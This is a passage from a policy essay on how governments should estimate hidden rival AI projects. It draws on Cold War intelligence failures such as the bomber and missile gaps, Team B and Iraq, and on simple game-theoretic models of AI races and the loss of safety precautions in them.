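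Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, went further in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, saying that security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case" (McNamara, 1967). He said American forces had to be able to absorb a full nuclear attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a society. He also said that he did not believe the Soviet Union was seriously trying to gain the ability to destroy America's retaliatory forces, though he couldn't be certain. This gave his audience both his best estimate and his planning assumption. The case for worst-case planning is strongest here, because the loss would have been total and permanent and the United States could afford the forces. A government that believes a hidden AI project could cause a similarly permanent loss can make the same argument.

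One difficulty is deciding how bad a case to assume. McNamara said "plausible", and the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* refers to the worst conditions "that can be reasonably postulated", but neither phrase gives a probability. An official who reads "plausible" as one chance in ten would plan for 1.3 million smuggled H100e, and one who reads it as one in a thousand would plan for 3.3 million. World production at least limits how many chips a rival could have, but anyone can raise a worst-case estimate of its capability by supposing that it has also stolen the best weights and found a training method ten times as efficient.

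A worst case is also hard to revise downwards. Suppose two years of strong monitoring find nothing, and the probability of a hidden project falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. An average or a percentile would fall too, but the worst project that could still exist may be almost as large as before. Officials have little reason to lower the figure, because if they are wrong the mistake will become public, whereas an overestimate may never be discovered.

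Finally, readers can't tell from a worst case alone how likely the analyst thinks a hidden project is. Someone who thinks one is 40 percent likely and someone who thinks it is 1 percent likely can write the same worst case. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that the EPA's political leaders usually received only the upper bound for a cancer risk, without the most likely value. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, calls it threat inflation when leaders describe a danger without giving its probability. Its example is someone who warns skiers on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches by telling them true stories from the Canadian Rockies. Such an avalanche is very unlikely in New Hampshire.

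Planning for the worst case can increase the danger. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a choice between two chemicals. One causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. The other has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. The second is more dangerous in the worst case, but on average it is half as dangerous. The same reasoning applies when a government divides money between threats. If analysts inflate the threat from stolen models tenfold and the threat from smuggled chips only twofold, officials will spend more on countering stolen models even if smuggled chips are really twice as dangerous. Analysts usually inflate the least understood threats the most, so those threats will tend to draw money away from better understood ones.

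Sunstein (2003) makes a more basic objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The strongest form of the principle requires governments to act against any possible harm, but this gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries a risk. The worst case could be a rival winning a race with a secret project, or a war over a data centre that turns out to be innocent. Somebody who plans only for the worst has to choose between these, and can't do that without considering how likely each one is.

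### Keeping the estimate honest

Analysts can avoid many of these mistakes by never passing on a cautious number alone. A report on smuggled chips might give a median of 660,000 H100e, the 90 percent interval, and a planning assumption of 1.3 million, "because the minister considers underestimating nine times as bad as overestimating". An office that received this would know how much margin the figure already contained. Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to separate estimates from policy choices in a similar way. They argue that this protects scientists from political pressure and stops politicians from having to accept policy choices disguised as findings. The Mercatus Center (2012) argued that American regulators had not maintained this separation, and that risk assessments commonly contained policy choices that science could inform but not determine.

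Two numbers are harder to use in a speech than one, and a leaked median could embarrass a minister who had acted on a much higher figure. But always reporting high figures also causes problems. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected policymakers who knew that the figures were inflated to discount them, each by a different amount. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) gives a military example, in which Israel's chief of staff had less influence over his colleagues in October 1973 because he had wrongly feared an attack that May.

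A report should record dissent for a similar reason. If two analysts believe that a rival has hidden 200,000 H100e and a third believes it has hidden 2 million, their average is 800,000, which none of them believes. The report should give both figures and the reason for the difference, which might be a resolvable disagreement about one informant. Some agencies appoint a colleague to argue the opposite case. *Analysis, War, and Decision* lists this and worst-case analysis among the remedies that either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems while solving old ones. Someone who disagrees because it is their job is easy to ignore. Structured methods, such as writing down each assumption and testing it, may work better. CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* quotes a veteran analyst who took about 20 years to fully appreciate them as a safeguard against relying on private judgement, informal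 debate and the boss's opinion.

The report should also state in advance what evidence would lower the number. In the invented example, an analyst using the physical upper bound could commit to cutting it from 200,000 to 50,000 H100e if investigators traced 150,000 of the missing chips to ordinary companies. For a suspected site, the commitment might depend on evidence about its electricity supply. If nobody can name evidence that would lower a figure, officials should treat it as an opinion about the rival's character. Analysts should also state what would raise the number, or the exercise will only lower it.

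A cautious estimate should be reviewed on a fixed date, whether or not anything alarming has happened, because it can become too low or too high over time. In December 2025, 1.3 million H100e was the 90th percentile of Epoch's estimate. If smuggling had continued at the 2025 rate and the relative spread had stayed the same, 1.3 million would have been only slightly above the 60th percentile a year later. An official still using that figure might not realise that its margin had almost gone. If smuggling had slowed and many of the chips had worn out, the figure would have been too high.

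Scoring past estimates is the hardest of these safeguards. *Analysis, War, and Decision* repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He would score highly on a count of correct answers, although he missed both world wars.

The scoring method has to match the number that officials asked for. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated three people forecasting a volatile asset price. A statistician knew how the price was generated and forecast its average, a pessimist always answered 0.05, and an optimist always answered 5. Measured by absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, and under another common measure the optimist won. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored or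 asking for a specific quantity, such as a quantile, and scoring it accordingly. Asking for the 90th percentile is therefore better than asking for "a cautious figure".

An estimate of a 90th percentile can be scored with a penalty of 0.9 for each unit it was too low and 0.1 for each unit it was too high. If the true stock was 660,000 H100e, an analyst who said 1.3 million would get a penalty of 64,000, while one who said 5 million to be safe would get 434,000. Over many estimates, the truth should exceed the 90th percentile about one time in ten. If it never did in 40 independent cases, the margins would almost certainly be too wide, because with accurate 90th percentiles that would happen only about 1.5 percent of the time. With 10 cases it would happen 35 percent of the time, so a short record is weak evidence that the margins are too wide.

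Estimates of hidden projects are hard to check because the projects are rarely discovered and an estimate can change what it describes. If a high estimate leads customs officers to break up a smuggling ring, the final total may be low because the officers acted on it. Analysts can get more practice by estimating things they can check later, such as next year's legal chip imports, the power use of a data centre whose owner will publish the figure, or the date of a rival company's next release. A bad record on these would be a reason to widen their ranges, though a good one wouldn't prove that they estimate secret projects well. They should also agree beforehand on what to do if the measure changes, as the Artificial Analysis index did.

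## What happened when governments had to guess a rival's arsenal?

Analysts can seldom check their estimates of a secret programme, but the United States has declassified many of its Cold War forecasts of Soviet weapons. Anyone can now compare them with what the Soviet Union went on to build. Most come from National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA usually drafted and other agencies could endorse or dispute in footnotes. Many of the forecasts were badly wrong, some too high and others too low.

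### The bomber gap

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, after allowing for aircraft under repair, inferred a fleet of up to 40, according to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

A March 1956 estimate forecast that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a propeller-driven heavy bomber. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, puts the largest heavy bomber force at 150, plus about 50 aircraft converted to refuel others. The forecast total of 700 was more than four times the 150 bombers. A 1954 forecast of 850 tankers by 1959 was worse, since the Soviet Union acquired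 only about 70.

American analysts had little evidence about Soviet factories and bases, and they admitted in their 1956 estimate that they couldn't forecast the Soviet force with satisfactory confidence. They therefore relied partly on what they thought Soviet leaders would need, reasoning that a country that wanted to strike American nuclear forces would have to build long-range bombers. They also noted that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls the analysts' reasoning mirror-imaging, because they assumed that Moscow would copy Washington's preference for a large bomber fleet.

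The US Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate. Advocates of air power were already asking for more aircraft before the display. In 1948 a presidential commission had called for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The government did speed up B-52 production, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare.

In July 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, photographed nine long-range bomber bases. The photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. Together with a closer study of Soviet factories, they brought the estimates down by 1958. They also helped the White House refuse requests for still more B-52s. But the CIA could not reveal the source of its new figures, so the public argument continued.

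### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. On 7 November a panel of outside experts warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither report that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in missiles. In December a special estimate predicted up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961.

Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret CIA study released in 2011, followed the later forecasts. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) adds the figures that each agency gave in 1960. The table shows how many ICBM launchers each forecast gave the Soviet Union in 1961:

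| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or main text | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | – | up to 500 | – |
| February 1960 | low end of the main range | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | – | 10–25 | – |
| **Actual number, mid-1961** | | **4** | |

For one date, even the lowest forecast in the August 1960 estimate was more than twelve times too high. Its forecasts for mid-1963 were 200, 400 and 700 launchers, and the true number was 91.

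The declassified estimate from June 1961 gave the Soviet Union 50 to 100 missiles, and September's still gave it 10 to 25. Analysts arrived at four in later years, after studying the whole Soviet programme, though people often say that satellites counted four in 1961. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* repeats the recollection of Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, that the June estimate found exactly four.

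The United States lacked information on where the Soviet missiles were. In April 1960 an interagency group finished assessing about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, rated four others as possible, and rated none as probable. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 whose route included two suspected sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter think the flight would have identified launch facilities at both. American flights over the Soviet Union then stopped.

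Analysts therefore had to decide what finding nothing meant. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow of the CIA asked American contractors what building a missile force involved, and Inlow worked out that 500 operational missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. So much work would have been hard for the Soviet Union to hide. The Air Force replied that the search was missing the evidence. Neither side could settle the dispute because nobody knew how likely the search was to detect a deployment. The June 1961 estimate left open whether the deployment was small or whether American coverage was poor and Soviet security good.

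Evidence from missile tests was also ambiguous. In November 1958 a panel of outside specialists expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July, but by August it had seen only 15. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviet Union had run into technical problems. The Air Force thought testing had slowed because the missile was ready. All of them assumed that the SS-6, which was still being tested, would go into service in large numbers. But its fuel had to stay extremely cold and could not remain in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders decided to wait for a better design.

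The Air Force, which operated the American long-range missiles and bombers, always gave the highest forecasts. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. Senators including John Kennedy used the alleged missile gap against Eisenhower. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also gained from a high figure. In 1959 he boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated this as fact.

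Several new sources ended the dispute within months. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 analysts had identified two launch complexes in pictures from that summer. Data from the test range showed that new missiles were replacing the SS-6. Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them the missile gap was a hoax. When Inlow read Penkovsky's first report, he realised that the evidence on Soviet production, deployment and training "really hadn't been much".

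By then the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs and was building more. Belfield thinks fear of a gap brought forward their development and stockpiling by about five years. This is plausible for the size of the force but less so for the technology, because the first American ICBM test, which failed, took place in June 1957, before Sputnik or the Gaither report.

American analysts expected too many missiles aimed at the United States and too few aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought the Soviet Union wanted about 250 launchers for medium and intermediate-range missiles, and it went on to deploy 709. Garthoff attributes the underestimate to American planners' habit of treating Europe as a secondary concern, which it was not for Moscow.

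Khrushchev's boasts were also a poor guide to the accuracy of his other claims. In January 1960 he said that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 members, about 700,000 fewer than the American estimate at the time. The CIA asked the military services to justify their figures, and they often couldn't. A new estimate that May largely confirmed Khrushchev's number.

### The missiles that analysts did not expect

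After 1961 the forecasts erred in the other direction. Garthoff compares several with the number of ICBM launchers that the Soviet Union eventually had:

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

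The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made these errors famous in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), which tested the popular belief that Washington always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defence secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972. The middle of the forecast range was higher than the actual number only twice, and the top was higher only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle forecast averaged 67 percent of the actual total.

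That percentage understates the forecasters' errors, because much of each total already existed when they made the forecast. Wohlstetter found that, among launchers not yet started at the time of the forecast, the Soviet Union built about three times as many for ICBMs as the middle forecast predicted. But forecasts for launchers already under construction were very accurate, averaging 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for missiles on submarines.

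Satellites could show analysts the missile silos under construction, but analysts had to guess how many more Soviet leaders would decide to build. American officials thought a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders thought so too. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted to deter an attack and had decided to build more than a thousand. Wohlstetter adds that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials towards low forecasts. When Soviet construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather or to prepare for a new model, commentators announced that the build-up was ending.

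A low forecast suited officials who thought the United States already had enough missiles. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, although Garthoff says this was mainly because putting several warheads on each missile was a better way to increase its strength. The estimators corrected their forecasts gradually as satellite images kept showing new silos, and in 1969 they concluded that the Soviet Union wanted at least rough parity.

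The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes the long debate that Wohlstetter's articles started. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied that the two powers resembled apes on a treadmill, and that Washington should show restraint and see whether Moscow did the same. His argument was about policy and did not refute Wohlstetter's count.

But the count has its own weaknesses. It begins in 1962, just after the largest overestimates. The 51 forecasts came from the same department, used similar assumptions and often covered the same weapons, so they are far from independent. The count also leaves out defensive weapons. In the late 1960s, estimates suggested that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down incoming missiles, but a treaty later limited each country to 100 at a single site. Counting launchers also leaves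 out how many warheads they carry. By 1980 the United States had 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had 6,000.

Wohlstetter thought officials sometimes overestimated, sometimes underestimated and occasionally got it right. This was a more modest conclusion than his critics sometimes implied. His evidence is enough to refute the claim that officials always overestimated.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s, the low forecasts of the previous decade had made some people in Washington suspect that the CIA was complacent. Members of the president's intelligence advisory board proposed that outsiders with a darker view of Soviet aims examine the same secret evidence and write a rival estimate. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976, and the group became known as Team B.

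In a report excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B accused the official estimators of treating deterrence as an alternative to being able to fight a nuclear war, when Soviet leaders might want both. The complaint was reasonable, because analysts had just spent years wrongly attributing American ideas about deterrence to Moscow.

But Team B replaced that assumption with its own, that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and might expect to achieve it within ten years. Garthoff checked its specific claims against what later became known:

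- Team B expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and the Soviet Union had 235. It also considerably overestimated how far the Backfire could fly.
- It overestimated the accuracy of the two newest large Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. This supported fears that a surprise attack could destroy American missiles in their silos.
- It expected a mobile system for shooting down missiles, which the Soviet Union never fielded.
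- It thought that economic limits were not restraining the military build-up and probably would not do so soon. Soviet leaders had in fact just cut back their rate of military spending, and they did not raise it for nine years.

Team B also treated missing evidence as a warning. American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and the panel thought this was ominous. No such threat appeared. Webster's remark about the military complex near Beijing rests on the same reasoning.

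Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He is hostile to the panel and defends the CIA throughout his chapter, but the numbers on bombers and missiles don't depend on his opinion. Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist in nuclear weapons, later reached a similar judgement about the missile threat. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), he notes that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union up to 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Garthoff puts the total number of Soviet strategic warheads in 1990, including those on submarines and bombers, at 10,700.

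Someone leaked Team B's conclusions to the press, which helped opponents of arms control. Some of the people behind the exercise were organising the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. According to Garthoff, the exercise had little direct effect on later estimates, and the changes that did occur were due to new evidence.

Team B is the closest thing in the historical record to a trial of deliberately pessimistic analysis, but it was a poor experiment because the organisers chose members for their views and convened no optimistic panel for comparison. At most, it shows that access to the same classified information did not stop a group with one strong assumption from making nearly all its errors in the same direction.

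### The Soviet biological weapons programme

American analysts had long known that the Soviet Union was studying germ warfare. The March 1956 bomber estimate, reprinted by the CIA, reports evidence of a research programme and lists anthrax, tularemia, plague and brucellosis as the main agents. But the analysts greatly underestimated what came later. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which bans such weapons, the Soviet government secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Part of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine business.

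The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and a biological weapons plant has much the same equipment as a vaccine factory. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax after a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, while some American scientists found the official explanation believable. Neither the deaths nor satellite pictures could show how large the Soviet weapons programme was.

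Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, changed the estimate after he defected to Britain in 1989. Western leaders still raised the matter only in private, because a public accusation would have been awkward while they were negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Belfield attributes the Soviet violation partly to Moscow's belief that the United States was ahead in genetics and would cheat too. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme and had its weapons destroyed.

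### Iraq, underestimated and then overestimated

During the 1980s, Iraq let IAEA inspectors visit its declared nuclear sites while it secretly tried to enrich uranium. One method used huge electromagnets, an approach the United States had tried in the Second World War and then abandoned. Western analysts were watching for modern centrifuges and had little reason to look for such an inefficient method. A low estimate was also convenient for governments that sold Iraq machinery and supported it against Iran. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors and an Iraqi defector revealed a much larger programme than analysts had suspected, and the inspectors dismantled it.

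UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and analysts had no inspection reports on what happened after that. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including at least 100 tonnes of chemical agent and possibly 500. They expected Iraq to have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, though State Department analysts disagreed with the nuclear judgement. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the survey team that searched the country afterwards found no chemical or biological stockpiles. Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

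The Senate committee that criticised the layering of judgements also found that analysts collectively presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. They read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, played down evidence against it, and did not use their agencies' methods for challenging assumptions. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq had disarmed, and called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. One important source on biological weapons, a defector known as Curveball, had made up his story. He had been talking to German intelligence, and the Americans relied mostly on second-hand reports of what he said.

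A high estimate of Iraq's weapons helped the governments that wanted a war. Both American inquiries said they had found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though neither was asked to assess how politicians used those judgements. Saddam Hussein also had some interest in a high estimate, because he wanted Iran to fear weapons he no longer had.

Lord Butler's 2004 British inquiry linked the two failures. It found that memories of having underestimated Iraq before 1991 had influenced later assessments, and that worst-case estimates risked becoming accepted wisdom once their caveats were dropped. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time the war began. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had seen no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Some of the evidence that the estimate was wrong was therefore available before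 the invasion, but the governments concerned gave it little weight.

### How much a few famous cases can support

These cases shouldn't be used to calculate an error rate, because they are famous for mistakes that were large, embarrassing or expensive. Garthoff lists other errors from the 1950s that few people remember, including forecasts of too many Soviet submarines and of aircraft carriers that the Soviet Union did not build, and says that none had an important influence on policy. He also records accurate forecasts. Between 1954 and early 1957, before Sputnik, the estimates put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In March 1963, analysts expected the medium and intermediate-range missile force to level off at 700 to 750 launchers, and the actual number was 709.

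The cases suggest that analysts can estimate what a rival has built more reliably than they can predict what it will choose to build. The forecasters Wohlstetter studied were accurate about silos under construction but poor at judging how many more Soviet leaders would order. In 1956 and 1964, analysts relied on assumptions about what Moscow "required" and made errors in opposite directions. An analyst who estimates a hidden AI project from what a rival's leaders must want relies on the same weak reasoning.

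A new kind of access usually helped more than further work on old evidence. Inlow told the CIA's director in 1960 that doubling or tripling the number of analysts probably wouldn't speed up progress much in the following year. Overhead photographs corrected the estimates behind the bomber and missile gaps, a defector revealed the size of the Soviet biological programme, and inspectors revealed Iraq's nuclear programme. The exception was the dispute over Soviet troop numbers, where closer questioning of the existing figures was enough.

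Correcting one error also sometimes led to the next. Wohlstetter thinks the missile gap was partly a reaction to an earlier underestimate of when the Soviet Union would test an ICBM. The discovery that the gap did not exist encouraged the low forecasts of the 1960s, which strengthened the demand for Team B. Estimates of Iraq's weapons programs followed the same pattern between 1991 and 2002. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask, after any intelligence failure, whether a new estimate changed because of new evidence or because the last one was embarrassing.

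## Can a cautious estimate cause the race it guards against?

A government that overestimates its rival usually builds more than it needs. The rival notices or guesses this, and may build more in turn. The first government's next estimate will then be higher, and its original caution will seem to have been right.

### A model of two nervous governments

A small model shows how this could happen. Each of two governments wants its AI effort to equal *a* times its rival's effort, and each overestimates that effort by a factor *u*. In every round, each one sets:

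own effort next round = a × u × rival's true effort this round

If a × u is above 1, both efforts grow every round. If it is below 1, both shrink. Starting from an effort of 100 on each side, the results after five rounds are:

| Ratio wanted (a) | Overestimate (u) | Growth per round | Effort after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (parity) | none | 1× | 100 |
| 1 (parity) | 1.5× | 1.5× | 759 |
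| 0.8 | 1.5× | 1.2× | 249 |
| 0.6 | 1.5× | 0.9× | 59 |
| 1.25 (a lead) | none | 1.25× | 305 |

In the second row, neither government wants to be ahead, but both end up with more than seven times the effort they started with. In the last row, the governments race even though neither makes a mistake, because they can't both have a 25 percent lead.

One government's overestimate is enough to start a race. If both governments want parity and only one overestimates its rival's effort, by a factor of 1.5, both efforts still grow 1.5× every two rounds, or about 22 percent a round. The government with accurate figures could stop the growth by accepting two-thirds of its rival's level, but that would be hard to defend in public.

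The factor u includes any margin that a government adds on purpose, but a margin on the hidden chips matters less when analysts can count most of the rest. The 90th percentile of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips is about 1.3 million H100e, about twice the median of 660,000. If the median is right, planning for the 90th percentile makes u about 2 for smuggled chips. But China also has about 1.2 million H100e that it bought legally or made itself. With those included, the estimate is 2.5 million instead of 1.86 million, so u for the whole stock is only about 1.3.

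The model leaves out budgets. Growth of 1.5× a round would multiply effort about a thousandfold in 17 rounds, which no country could afford. When the poorer side reaches its limit, the richer one settles at a × u times that limit and the race ends.

It also leaves out delay. Data centres take a year or more to build, and analysts may correct their estimate in the meantime, as they did in 1961 when satellite images disproved the missile gap. But a government may still finish what it ordered based on the old estimate, and the United States kept building missiles after 1961.

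The most important omission for AI is that companies are already racing for commercial reasons. If a round takes two years, growth of 1.5× a round is about 22 percent a year, while Epoch found that the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" on safety. Correcting a government's estimate of its rival would do little to slow the commercial race, but it could affect what governments control, such as export rules, secret military projects and how much safety testing they require.

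Cold War history only partly fits the model. Fear of Soviet missiles helped enlarge the American force, but the Soviet build-up continued for years after the United States stopped adding launchers.

### Why defence can look like attack

A race can also start when both sides' estimates are correct, because what one state does to feel safer often makes another feel less safe, and neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, the best-known scholar of the dilemma, argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. A state that builds bombers alarms others even if it only wants to deter an invasion, whereas coastal forts are unlikely to alarm anyone.

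AI does badly on both counts. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A hidden data centre training a model to find and repair flaws in a country's power grid would look just like one training a model to attack another country's grid, and the same model might well do both.

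Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI often favours attackers over defenders. Their main examples are engineered diseases, which can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and infrastructure that runs on software nobody has updated for years. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is harder to attack. The balance between attack and defence therefore differs between targets, and a government could shift it towards defence by updating its systems.

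Jervis also studied states' tendency to be too pessimistic about why a rival is arming. This error differs from miscounting, since analysts could know a rival's chip stock exactly and still misjudge what the chips are for. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the problem in AI: "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression." This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how often it happens.

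### When knowing more makes a race riskier

The reaction model counts only effort, but a race can also be dangerous because the competitors stop being careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

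A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. They did this for three levels of information:

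- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, two equal teams each win half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e. The cost is an extra ε/2 chance of disaster. These balance at a safety level of μ/2e, or full safety if that is above 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful, because strong teams expect to win anyway.
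- If everybody knows everything, the leader is just careful enough that the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it takes only 30 percent of full precautions.

For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
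|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Full knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the first row, but riskier when skill matters more. With private knowledge, a reckless winner is possible only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ rises. With full knowledge, a reckless winner is possible whenever the two teams are close in skill. These percentages describe an invented contest and don't measure how likely a real AI disaster is.

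One unrealistic assumption is that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), not enmity, k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is the race's decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

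When states learn about a rival's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. In the researchers' main example, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. They think decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the path was much clearer, and the Manhattan Project later went ahead with its first test even though some of its scientists still feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

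If this is right, better monitoring reassures governments early in a race but could make its last stage more dangerous. Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident states sound about progress, and in 2023 they thought the excitement about language models was probably premature. In 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its own successors. If he is correct, the race may be moving into the range where openness is riskier.

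### Does fear of a leader make the weaker side give up?

Armstrong's group and Emery-Xu's group give their states either accurate information or none. Neither works out what happens if a state has a confident estimate that is wrong. But the formulas for full knowledge can show what a mistaken state would do, if it believed its estimate. In this example, a state has a capability of 1.4, its rival's is 0.6, enmity is 0.5 and the higher score always wins:

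| Overestimate of the rival | Where the state thinks it stands | Its safety level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 ahead | 100% |
| 2× | 0.2 ahead | 40% |
| 2.3× | Level | 0% |
| 3× | 0.4 behind | 40% |
| 4× | 1.0 behind | 50% |

The state is actually far ahead and wins in every row, so the overestimate only makes its victory more dangerous. The worst error makes the race look close. With a larger error, the state believes it will probably lose, and it has less reason to gamble because it still gets some benefit if its rival succeeds. But if enmity (e) were 1, a state that thought it was behind would take no precautions at all.

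*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between a technology leader and a laggard, similarly concludes that if the laggard is weak or the two are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by Stafford and others, in which a bigger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

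Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the gap between the superpowers was small and visible to everyone, and a race followed. South Africa hid its bomb programme, and no rival raced to match it. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and accept it. Soviet leaders in the 1950s exaggerated their missile force, hoping the United States would give up, but it built faster instead.

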